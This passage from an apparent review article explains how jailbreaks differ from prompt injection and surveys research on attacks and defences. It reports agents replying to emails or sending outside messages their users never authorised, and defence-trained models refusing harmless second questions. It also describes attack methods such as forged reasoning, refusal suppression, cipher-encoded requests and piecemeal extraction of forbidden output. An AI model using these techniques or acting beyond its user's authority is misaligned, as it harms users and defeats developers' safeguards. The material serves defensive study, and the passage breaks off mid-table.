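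Jailbreaks and prompt injection also differ in who can fix them. Only the model's developer can retrain a model to keep its rules. Operators can add filters, but they cannot change the refusals the model has learned. An application's developer can do much more about injection, by limiting what data and tools the agent has when it reads untrusted text. The model's developer still has to teach the model whose instructions to follow. Siu and colleagues add that an agent can be secure against jailbreaks and still vulnerable to direct injection.

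The table applies both definitions to ten cases.

| Case | Jailbreak? | Prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|
| A user with no system prompt to override disguises a request for a drug recipe, and the model complies | Yes | No |
| A customer gets a shop's chatbot to reveal its pricing method | No | Yes, direct |
| A stranger's email makes an assistant forward private messages | No | Yes, indirect |
| A buyer's invented policy makes an agent pay too large a refund | No | Yes, indirect |
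| A user overrides a system prompt that contains the developer's image rules, and gets a forbidden image | Yes | Yes, direct |
| A web page makes a coding agent write malware that it normally refuses to write | Yes | Yes, indirect |
| A recipe sets the oven temperature for a user who chose that recipe | No | No |
| A buyer lies about the damage, and the agent reports the buyer's reason as asked | No | No, misinformation |
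| An employee asks for salaries, and the agent uses its own access to answer | No | No, confused deputy |
| Old release notes make a chatbot answer as a gerbil | No | No attacker, but the same weakness |

Attacks that count as both prompt injection and jailbreaking are common enough to matter. Willison points out that many chat products put some of their safety rules in the system prompt, such as ChatGPT's restrictions on image generation. A user who overrides that prompt through direct injection can break a developer's safety rule. Jailbreaking methods can also defeat defences against injection. For instance, a machine-optimised string may get a planted instruction past a model set up to detect such instructions.

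Siu and colleagues' framework doesn't fit the malware case well. They define a jailbreak by the user's objective, which must be one the agent may not pursue. In the malware case, the user asked only for ordinary programming help, and the forbidden objective came from the web page. Their definition also counts a plain request for a biological weapon as a jailbreak attempt, even though the user does nothing to get around the model's refusal.

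### How official lists classify the two

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes a widely used list of the ten main risks in language-model applications. Its entry *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* calls jailbreaking "a form of prompt injection" in which the attacker's inputs make the model disregard its safety protocols entirely. The entry still treats the two differently, because it advises developers to reduce injection through system prompts and input handling but does not consider those safeguards enough to prevent jailbreaks.

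OWASP published a new edition of its top 10 security risks for LLM applications in August 2026. Prompt injection kept first place, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports relatively few recorded incidents. The ranking therefore rests more on practitioners' judgement than on a count of past attacks. Jailbreaking has no category of its own in the list published in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (2026).

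MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The security vendor Pillar Security, in its post *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, interprets ATLAS as treating jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, as OWASP does. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has its own taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Damianakis and Psounis compared all three schemes and found that they share little beyond the division between direct and indirect injection. An organisation that reports incidents under more than one scheme therefore can't assume that the categories match.

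### Is jailbreaking a kind of prompt injection?

There is some logic to grouping prompt injection and jailbreaking together. Both use a written input to make the model behave as it shouldn't, and a single category keeps a taxonomy simple. They also share many techniques. Damianakis and Psounis found that injections use personas, refusal suppression and meaningless-looking strings, all familiar from jailbreak research. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang take a middle position, in which jailbreaking can be a subclass of prompt injection or one of its goals, alongside others such as stealing data and misusing tools.

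The best argument for grouping jailbreaking with prompt injection is based on the ranking of authority. If a developer's rules are a model's highest-ranking instructions, a user who gets round them has overridden someone with more authority. The shopping bot's customer does the same thing one level lower in the ranking. On this view, every jailbreak by a user is a direct injection against the developer.

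But the argument treats a refusal learned in training as if it were an instruction in the context. A model with no system prompt still refuses many harmful requests, and a user who disguises such a request has no trusted text to override. When the model answers a harmful request written in cipher, it can correctly identify the user as the author and still fail to apply its rule to the content. In an injection, the content may be ordinary, and the model's mistake is to accept it from the wrong source.

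Sander Schulhoff, who runs the training company Learn Prompting, used to treat jailbreaking as a subset of injection. In the company's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, he says a discussion involving Willison, Goodside and Greshake changed his mind. He now describes injection as overriding a developer's instructions and jailbreaking as bypassing a model's safety mechanisms. He also says jailbreaks involve no developer instructions, which is too strong, because people jailbreak commercial chatbots that have system prompts. Damianakis and Psounis more accurately treat the categories as overlapping, with neither containing the other.

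The difference matters to anyone buying a defence. Willison warned that a detector trained on jailbreaks may block a user who asks for a napalm recipe as a bedtime story, yet allow an email with instructions for an assistant to forward sales figures. Those instructions contain nothing a safety filter would flag as harmful. According to Pillar Security, some product pages advertise protection from prompt injection without specifying whether that means jailbreaks, direct injection, indirect injection or a combination.

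## Why models confuse data with instructions

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, a database attack that web developers have largely learned to prevent. SQL injection works when a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command. If the text contains part of a command, the database runs that too. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C argues that the remedy for SQL injection has no equivalent for language models.

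The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the developer sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. The database fixes the structure of the command before the text goes in, so it can only treat the text as a value. If a visitor enters a command to delete the customer table, the database searches for a customer with that text as their name.

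A prompt has no blank reserved for data. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a sentence telling the model to approve it. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's sentence go through the same computation, in which "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train models to favour instructions over data, or mark the data in the prompt, but he sees these as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology doesn't have. Hardy could fix his compiler by tying permissions to particular files, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks developers may never eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

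His argument shows that nothing guarantees the separation, but not how often a model will get it wrong. Human recruiters also read their instructions and the CVs with the same pair of eyes, and few of them would obey a CV. To explain why attacks keep working, the argument needs some claims about how models tell one source from another:

- All text reaches the model as one sequence of tokens.
- A role label has only the force that training gives it.
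- Models judge the source of text partly by its style.
- Attackers control the style of what they write.

If all of these are true, an attacker can gain some of a user's authority by writing like a user, even when every label in the context is correct.

An attacker usually can't forge the special tokens that label each message's role, because the software that converts text to tokens keeps them out of message contents, as Penman (2026) points out in *Semantic Overlays*. But these tokens mark only the edges of a message. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a given word has the same embedding in a system prompt as in a web page, so the model has to work out the word's role from the tokens around it. Nothing in the computation stops a tool result from influencing the agent's next action, and nothing could do so completely, because the agent called the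 tool in order to use the result.

Few people would dispute that attackers control their own style. Whether models rely on style is a question for experiment.

### How role probes work

Researchers had already swapped instructions between the system and user labels and found that the model's output often stayed the same. Ye and colleagues point out that the output alone can't show whether the model misjudged the source of the text or judged it correctly and ignored the ranking of system over user instructions.

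They therefore looked at hidden states, the numbers a model computes for each token at each layer. They trained role probes, simple classifiers that take a token's hidden state and give a probability for each of five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool.

To train the probe, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of ordinary text for each model and put every passage under all five labels. Because the words were identical each time, the probe could learn only the traces that the labels left in the hidden states. In real conversations, messages with user labels also sound like users, so a probe trained on them could have learned the style instead of the label.

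They first tried the probes on a short conversation about growing tomatoes, using OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. With the correct labels, the probes gave tokens in the model's reasoning an average probability of 85 per cent of being reasoning, compared with 3 per cent for the user's messages and 5 per cent for the final answers. When the researchers removed every label, the figure for the reasoning was still 83 per cent. They then put the whole conversation under a single user label, mislabelling the reasoning. The probes again gave the reasoning an 85 per cent probability of being reasoning, and a 2 per cent probability of being user text.

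These probes had learned to detect only the traces of labels, yet they responded to style when the labels were absent or false. The model therefore seems to represent text labelled as reasoning and text written like reasoning in much the same way. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion.

One conversation about tomatoes is weak evidence, so they repeated the test on 200 conversations and four open models. This time they put user messages under the tool label, as happens when an attacker hides a user-like command in a web page. If the label alone determined the readings, the user reading would fall to about zero and the tool reading would rise to about 100 per cent.

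| Model | Read as user text, correct label | Read as user text, tool label | Read as tool output, tool label |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The false label lowered the user reading by 3 to 12 percentage points, so labels have some effect, but a much smaller one than style.

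Position was the main cue for system prompts in gpt-oss-20b. Unlabelled text at the start of the context scored close to 100 per cent as system text, while a correctly labelled system prompt that began at the 100th token scored about 5 per cent. This may help explain why the later parts of long system prompts have less influence on a model.

### Role confusion and attack success

A misread role matters for security only if it changes what the model does. To test whether it does, Ye and colleagues added invented text in the style of a model's own reasoning to harmful requests and to web pages. The altered harmful requests succeeded 60 per cent of the time on average across six OpenAI models that had refused nearly all of the plain versions. The rates were 17 to 52 per cent for the GPT-5 family and above 80 per cent for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models. Absurd justifications succeeded almost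 as often as plausible ones, at 60 and 63 per cent.

The researchers then had another language model rewrite each forgery so that it kept the argument but lost the style. Attack success fell from 61 to 10 per cent, with a large drop in every model. In gpt-oss-20b, the probes had given the forged text a 79 per cent probability of being the model's reasoning, compared with 68 per cent for its real reasoning. After the rewrite, the figure for the forged text fell to 29 per cent. A loss of persuasiveness is unlikely to explain why the rewrites failed, since absurd arguments had worked almost as well as plausible ones.

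A separate experiment tested ordinary injection, without forged reasoning, on gpt-oss-20b using the same web-page task. Across 1,000 attempts, the planted command to upload secrets stayed the same, but the surrounding text came from 212 templates that made different claims about the command's source or none. Before the agent generated anything, the probes scored how strongly the model represented the command as user text. The attack success rate rose almost steadily with this score, from 2 per cent in the lowest group to 70 per cent in the highest. The score still predicted success after the researchers controlled for the role each template claimed.

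These experiments are good but not conclusive evidence that role confusion contributes to prompt injection. In both, the internal reading and the behaviour changed together when the researchers changed the text. Altering the hidden states while leaving the text alone would test cause more directly.

The findings also cover a limited set of models. Ye and colleagues probed only the four in the table, which have 20 to 120 billion parameters. They tried forged reasoning on nine: the two gpt-oss models, o4-mini, three sizes of GPT-5, and GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2-Instruct and MiniMax-M2 from other developers. Probes need access to hidden states, so outsiders can't use them on closed models such as GPT-5. Developers have since released several newer generations of models. Penman cites a blog post and a post on X from July 2026 reporting that Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 could still confuse the user's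 turns with their own, but two posts don't show how common the problem is.

Ye and colleagues expect newer models to learn to catch forged reasoning, as they have learned to catch older attacks. That wouldn't necessarily mean they had become better at recognising sources. A model can ignore a command planted in a web page because it recognises the page as data, or because the command resembles attacks from its training. Only recognising the page as data would protect it from an unfamiliar attack.

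### Training models to respect the labels

One objection is that a learned distinction needn't be weak. Models also learn grammar from examples and rarely get it wrong. On this view, models rely on style because developers haven't yet trained them well enough to rely on labels.

Instruction-hierarchy training, which Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2024, aims to teach a model which instructions to follow. Developers train the model on examples in which instructions from different sources conflict, and the correct response follows the source with more authority. Two related methods focus on separating instructions from data. StruQ fine-tunes a model on prompts that put instructions and data in separate sections, with correct answers that ignore any commands in the data section. SecAlign uses pairs of responses to train the model to prefer ignoring a planted command over obeying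 it.

These methods work very well against fixed sets of attacks, but much less well against attackers who adapt to them. According to figures Penman collected, StruQ cut the success rate of one fixed set from 96 per cent to zero on Llama-7B, and SecAlign cut it from 51 per cent to zero on a version of Llama 3.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, studied what models learn from StruQ and SecAlign. They put two harmless exam questions in a single prompt. Without a defence, Llama 3 refused the second question 4 per cent of the time on MMLU, a general knowledge test. After StruQ training, it refused the second question 90 per cent of the time but the first only 6 per cent. Its accuracy on the second question fell from 62 to 5 per cent. Mistral, another open model, refused the second question about 90 per cent of the time after SecAlign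 training.

The models probably learned to reject late, extra tasks because such tasks were usually attacks in the training data. Adding a word that is common in attacks, such as "override", to a harmless prompt also raised false refusals by up to 50 per cent, while other technical words did not. To some extent, these models had learned to recognise what attacks look like instead of where the text came from.

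Li and colleagues tested two defences on two older model families, and a commercial developer can use far more varied training data. But Ye and colleagues' agent tests on commercial models fit the same pattern. Ordinary injections succeeded no more than 2 per cent of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where they succeeded 26 per cent of the time. With a paragraph of forged reasoning added, the same attacks succeeded 56 to 70 per cent of the time. If the models had treated the whole web page as data, that paragraph shouldn't have mattered.

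### Marking data inside the model

Other researchers have tried to give the model better information about sources. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, target the fact that a word has the same embedding wherever it appears. In their design, software records whether each token is instruction or data, and the model rotates the embeddings of the data tokens. It takes the numbers in pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

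(a, b) → (−b, a)

The rotation preserves the lengths of the embeddings and the angles between them, so the relationships among data tokens stay intact. But the same word has different numbers as data than as an instruction, from the first layer onwards. The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters, but the model needs fine-tuning to learn to use it. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned on about 52,000 ordinary examples that contained no attacks.

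The ASIDE paper tested its method with SEP, a benchmark that adds an unrelated question to a task. The question appears either among the instructions, where the model should answer it, or in the data, where it shouldn't. A model gets a high separation score if it makes that distinction. ASIDE raised scores by 12.3 percentage points on Llama 2 7B and by 44.1 on Mistral 7B, with other models in between. The comparison models already made reasonable use of labels, with special tokens around the data and a written explanation of which part was which.

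The effect on attacks was smaller. Averaged across models, the success rate of injections planted in text fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent on one benchmark. On another, with prompts unlike the training data, it fell only from 45 to 36 per cent. An attacker who writes only text can't undo the rotation, so the successful attacks worked even though the model had an accurate signal of each token's role. Training on attacks might have lowered the rates further. The models had between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the tests were single exchanges, not long agent tasks. ASIDE also requires the software to identify the data in advance, which is easy for an incoming email but harder for a document that a user pastes into a chat.

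Penman's semantic overlays mark text outside the token sequence and leave the original model unchanged. Software marks a stretch of the context, such as a retrieved web page. A small trained network called an adapter then adjusts the hidden states of the marked tokens at every layer except the first. It does not adjust the other tokens, so a prompt with no marks runs exactly as before. Penman compares the mark to the setting that stops a computer from executing part of its memory.

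The adapters learn from examples. If a passage contains a planted command, the target is the answer the original model gives with the command removed. If the passage is clean, the target is the model's usual answer, so the mark should not affect the output. In other examples, the model has to copy marked text exactly, which keeps the text readable to it.

On Qwen3.5-9B, the overlay raised the SEP separation score from 24.3 to 98.8 per cent, after Penman corrected an error in the benchmark's scoring. Attack success fell from 99.0 to 0.5 per cent on the AlpacaFarm benchmark, and from 12.8 per cent to zero on AgentDojo, which tests agents that use tools. The agent still completed 89.7 per cent of its ordinary tasks, compared with 90.7 per cent before.

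The SEP score is weaker evidence for overlays than it seems. Penman also fine-tuned the same model on the same data without any marker, and it reached 97.8 per cent separation. SEP resembles the training data, so any method trained on that data should do well. The overlay did less damage, however. With it, the model still answered the extra question 93.1 per cent of the time when the question came from the trusted instructions, compared with 63.8 per cent for the model fine-tuned without a marker.

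Overlays do answer the claim that all information about sources must reach the model as tokens. No text in a web page can create or remove a mark. The model's response to the mark still comes from training, however, and an attacker can look for text that defeats that training. Penman found several weaknesses:

- An attacker with access to the weights, using software to optimise the text, succeeded on 72 per cent of 50 test items. Further training against attacks brought this down to 14 per cent.
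- An attack in which another model kept rewriting the planted text succeeded on 10.8 per cent of 400 items without access to the weights.
- The overlay targets commands, so it does not cover false statements.
- If the user asks the model to follow the steps in a marked document, the model follows them, including any that an attacker has added.

Penman tested the method on only two small models, and nobody has yet tried adaptive attacks on agents that use it.

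Another possible defense is to keep attackers from controlling the style of the text, for instance by having software rewrite every web page in neutral prose before the agent reads it. Ye and colleagues' rewriting experiment suggests that this would help against forged reasoning. It would help less against text that imitates users, because users have no single style to remove.

### When correct labels are not enough

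Most of these defences assume that a model would be safe if it could reliably separate instructions from data. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, dispute this. They describe an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The label correctly identifies the email as outside data, and the statement about approval isn't a command. The right response depends on whether the department head did approve the refund. An agent that ignores the statement will refuse genuine requests as well as fraudulent ones. In Zhang and colleagues' refund cases, by contrast, the user's request always made clear which source should decide.

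Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. For example, a patient's test results may properly go to a doctor but not to an employer. The relevant norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is and the terms on which it is shared. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five factors to an agent's actions. They describe an injection as an attempt to make an action look appropriate by misrepresenting one of these factors or by distorting the agent's judgement of what is legitimate.

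One test of current defences used 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause. One claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply, and the other said only that an automatic reply would be fine. Two detectors from Meta had to pick out the emails that claimed authority. They scored 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The task is hard because an email cannot show what its recipient has authorised.

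They also gave the emails to an assistant with two kinds of request. When the user asked for a reply, Llama 3.3 70B and a version of it trained with SecAlign both correctly sent one more than 97 per cent of the time. When the user asked only for a summary, the assistant should never have replied, but Llama replied to 54.0 per cent of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8 per cent of the neutral ones. The SecAlign version replied to 88.2 and 85.1 per cent respectively. The false claim of authority added only 3 or 4 percentage points in each case, so the main failure was that the models went beyond the user's request.

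Newer models made a related mistake without any attack, misjudging how far a sender's authority went even though the source of the message was clear. In the message, a colleague asked an assistant to carry out an internal task, which the assistant's user had authorised, and to email an outside contact, which the user had not authorised. GPT-5.2 sent the outside email in 65 per cent of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 per cent. When the user stated that outside emails needed approval, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped sending them and GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12 per cent.

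The paper's highest attack success rate, 96.7 per cent of 150 scenarios, comes from a different kind of test. An attacking model revised its emails, up to 15 times in each of three runs, until an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent a reply that its user hadn't authorised. The original emails succeeded in only 0.67 per cent of scenarios. Most often, the email quoted an invented earlier message from the user, which the assistant took as genuine. This looks more like role confusion than evidence against correct labels, because an assistant that kept in mind that the quotation came from a stranger's email could have refused to rely on it.

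But that caution would have a price, because people do forward genuine approvals. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian set out the dilemma formally by comparing two situations. In one, the approval is real and the agent should act. In the other, an attacker has invented it, and the agent sees exactly the same evidence. Because the evidence is the same, the agent must act with the same probability p in both:

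chance of carrying out the attack = p

chance of refusing the genuine request = 1 − p

When an attack looks identical to a genuine request, an agent that falls for only 5 per cent of such attacks will also refuse 95 per cent of the matching genuine requests. Neither better training nor better labels can change this. A human clerk who had only the same email to go on would face the same choice.

The clerk would probably phone the head of the department. An agent can similarly ask its user, check a digital signature or look up the approval in the company's records. The two situations then no longer look the same, so the dilemma disappears for that claim. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that their proof doesn't show that indistinguishable cases will always exist, since this depends on what a particular agent can check. They expect such cases to become more common as agents work with less supervision,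 because each method of checking covers only some of the claims an attacker could invent.

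## Why safety training and filters leave jailbreaks possible

Most jailbreak requests come from the user, so an agent can't defend against them by checking with the user, as it can when it doubts where a message came from. Some causes of jailbreaks lie in how developers train models to refuse. Another cause is that harmful and harmless requests can look the same, which also limits what a filter can do.

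### Competing objectives

Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) called this problem "competing objectives" and built two kinds of jailbreak to test it.

One kind of jailbreak prompt asks the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The instruction looks harmless, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes the phrase. Refusals rarely follow such a phrase in ordinary text, so an answer becomes the most probable continuation. Another kind forbids the words that refusals usually contain, which makes the first tokens of a refusal less probable.

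Both worked on GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. When the researchers replaced the cheerful phrase with a plain greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the forbidden answers. When they reversed the list of forbidden words, so that the prompt encouraged apologies, it gave no forbidden answer to any test request. So adding extra text was not enough by itself to cause the failures.

The competing-objectives explanation remains a hypothesis about what happens inside the model. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the reasons safeguards fail as insufficiently understood. The forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues tested worked mainly because of its style, which suggests a further cause.

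### Mismatched generalisation

The other cause Wei and colleagues identified is mismatched generalisation, in which safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the training that gives a model its abilities. GPT-4's pretraining included enough encoded text for it to read requests written in Base64, a standard way of turning data into letters and digits, but its safety training probably contained few such requests or none. The model could therefore follow an encoded request without having learned to refuse it.

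Wei and colleagues tested attacks based on both causes on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on more than 96 per cent of the harmful requests, including all 32 that came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. The researchers counted any answer on the forbidden topic as a success, whether or not it was accurate.

Developers can add ciphers and rare languages to the training data, but not every combination. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested whether compound attacks can succeed by combining techniques that a model resists individually. Its results suggest that mismatched generalisation remains a problem.

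Wei and colleagues also predicted that larger models would not solve the problem and might make it worse, because new abilities give attackers new ways to disguise harmful requests. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Later tests support the prediction that larger models would not solve the problem. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that capability benchmark scores explained only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). He attributed the improvements he had seen to developers' investment in safeguards.

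### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

Refusal training can also leave most of an answer unprotected. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with the base models from which developers had made them. At each position k in a harmful answer y to a request x, they measured

D_KL( π_aligned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k) )

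This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much the two models' probabilities for the next token differ, given the answer so far. In both Llama 2 and Gemma, an open model from Google, the divergence was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones, so safety training had mostly changed how the models began their answers.

Suppose a base model begins a harmful answer with probability 0.5 and, once it has begun, finishes it with probability 0.9. Training that affects only the opening might cut the first probability to 0.001 and leave the second unchanged. The model would then look very safe in ordinary tests, but an attacker who can force the opening would get the whole answer nine times out of ten. Qi and colleagues tested this by starting the models' replies with the first tokens of a harmful answer. Attack success rose from near zero to over 50 per cent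 as they supplied more tokens.

Starting a reply with a refusal can also reduce harmful answers from a model that has had no safety training. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of test requests, but the rate fell to 2.1 per cent when the researchers started its replies with an apology and the words "but I cannot".

Qi and colleagues attribute the shortcut to how models are trained. People who write example answers don't start to explain a crime and then refuse halfway. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own replies, and once nearly all of them open with a refusal, it gets almost no practice at stopping later. To fix this, the researchers trained models on examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made the models more resistant to several attacks.

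Researchers have since extended the effect of safety training further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training method with a standard form of preference tuning. It measures how strongly training suppressed each token of unsafe answers. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average over three models was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the staged one. Shallow refusals are therefore a fault of particular training methods, and developers can reduce it.

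Models also seem to detect harmful content even when they continue to produce it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes experiments that inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through an answer. The model's hidden states at that marker distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, and the difference became clearer as the answer grew longer. A defence can read this signal even when the model continues to answer.

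### Harmful and harmless requests with the same content

Better refusal training doesn't help when an attacker and someone with a good reason to ask would send the same request, as in the Fable 5 dispute over code that tests repairs. A model with no other information must treat both requests the same way. Similarly, an agent must treat real and invented approvals the same way if it can't distinguish them.

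Attackers can also disguise a harmful question by rephrasing it as an innocent one. This was one of the two most successful strategies when Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited people to attack Anthropic's filters. Many of the answers earned marks for general science, and the researchers thought these answers were much less useful to an attacker than their scores implied. They had trouble separating ordinary knowledge from practical help even when they could read the answers.

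Cautious filters burden some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that a filter for chemical weapons caused few extra refusals overall, but noticeably more for harmless chemistry questions.

### Rare behaviour and longer prompts

Some researchers have tried to prove that no amount of effort can close these gaps. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part, P₋, and a well-behaved part, P₊:

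P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

Alignment training makes α very small but not zero. The attacker then fills the prompt with sentences that P₋ would be more likely to write than P₊. Each such sentence is evidence that the text comes from P₋, so the model gives that part more weight when it continues. If each sentence multiplies the odds by about e^β, the two parts have equal weight after roughly log(1/α)/β sentences. The theorem guarantees that the model's average behaviour comes within ε of the level that defines the bad part after

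(1/β) · [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4] sentences.

Making a behaviour rarer gives developers little protection, because the length of the prompt needed to elicit it grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at between 18 and 30 for Llama models, and β at between 5 and 20, which puts the point of equal weight at between one and six sentences. Making the behaviour a million times rarer would add fewer than three sentences, even at the lowest value of β. Attacks that fill the context with many examples, which researchers described a year later, are consistent with this analysis.

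The proof makes the strong assumptions that the bad part stays bad whatever the prompt contains and that each sentence keeps providing evidence that separates the two parts. If training removed a behaviour completely, α would be zero and the theorem would not apply. Nobody can extract the two parts from a real model, so the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 to behave badly and used it as a stand-in for P₋. Their experiments covered traits such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration.

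Even a short prompt may be hard to find, because an attacker needs a source of text that resembles P₋, and a closed model may not provide one easily. The theorem also concerns the model's tendency to behave badly, not its ability to give correct instructions for a weapon. It covers only a model working alone, whereas a deployed system might have a filter that reads the prompt and blocks a long passage of openly bad behaviour.

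### Harmful tasks made from harmless parts

Filters have limits of their own. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe an attack in which a user requests the parts of a forbidden result in separate conversations. Ransomware, for example, is made of functions that each have ordinary uses. If w is the forbidden result, e₁ to e_n are permitted parts and S is the way they fit together, then

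w = S(e₁, e₂, …, e_n)

A filter that checks one conversation at a time can correctly approve every part of a forbidden answer and still fail to stop a user from getting the whole. Even if the filter permits only two different replies, a user could let one stand for 0 and the other for 1, and ask for the forbidden answer one binary digit at a time.

This shows that checking each reply separately can't guarantee safety, but the attack may be impractical. Extracting a 2,000-character answer, at eight digits per character, would take 16,000 conversations, and the model would have to work out exactly the same answer each time. More realistic versions need a user who already knows how the parts fit together. Glukhov and colleagues accept this and point out that someone who could assemble a forbidden text from single letters would have to know it already. They recommend access controls and user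 monitoring, which can make such attacks riskier but don't rule them out.

They also prove that if the user and the model can agree on any reversible code, a filter that checks only the model's output must block everything or nothing to be certain. This is because a harmless-looking reply may be an encoded harmful one. The proof assumes that the model can apply the code without mistakes, and it doesn't cover a filter that also checks the conversation in which the user set up the code.

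### Filters weaker than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers filters that run much faster than the model they guard. Developers want fast filters because every message has to pass through them. The paper's proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but cannot be opened without a set amount of computation.

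Any harmless message can be worded in many ways. In the proof, the attacker uses the choice of wording to encode a puzzle that contains a harmful instruction. The model recovers the puzzle from the wording, spends the time needed to solve it and follows the instruction. A filter that runs faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish the message from a harmless one.

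The theorem shows only that some model with this weakness exists, not that any model on sale has it. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them, as in the 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Encoded requests are a milder example that occurs in practice, since a large model may be able to decode a request that a small filter can't.

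The result applies only to filters outside the model, with no access to its weights or internal computations. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety has to draw on the model's internals, and some newer defences do.

### How classifiers raise the cost

Despite these results, a defence can be useful without being perfect. If a jailbreak takes weeks of skilled work, many attackers will give up, and the developer has more time to notice the others. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the best-documented attempt to make jailbreaks this difficult. They aim to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

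The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. A language model uses it to generate examples of both, and software varies them with translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaking methods. Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers on these examples. The input classifier reads the user's prompt before the model answers. After every token of the answer, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, software stops the reply. A lower threshold catches more attacks but blocks more harmless answers.

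In the main test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as one from a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task, and none of the 113 reports met the target. One appeared to meet it, but only because a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. Anthropic's later summary, *next generation constitutional classifiers*, lists one universal jailbreak in a bug bounty, but it is unclear whether this refers to the same test.

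The prototype was too strict to use because it refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A later version, aimed only at chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7 per cent. It blocked more than 95 per cent of automated attacks in a test, while the model alone blocked 14 per cent. However, people had not spent thousands of hours attacking the later version, so the 2025 results don't show that a single system was both practical and highly resistant.

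*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an improved design and identifies two weaknesses in the old one. Attackers could scatter a request across harmless-looking material, or have the model reply in terms that made sense only to someone who had seen the prompt. But two attacks of this type also cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 and 49 per cent.

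The researchers replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. This answers much of Glukhov and colleagues' objection to output filters, although the classifier can't connect requests made in separate conversations. To reduce computation, they added a lightweight first check that passes only suspicious exchanges to the full classifier. In the final version, the first check is a probe that reads the guarded model's hidden states, much as Ye and colleagues' role probes do, so Ball and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to it. The probe sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a second classifier, and the system combines their scores.

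In the table, a jailbreak is high-risk if it led the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Computing cost, compared with the old classifiers | Red-team attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused |
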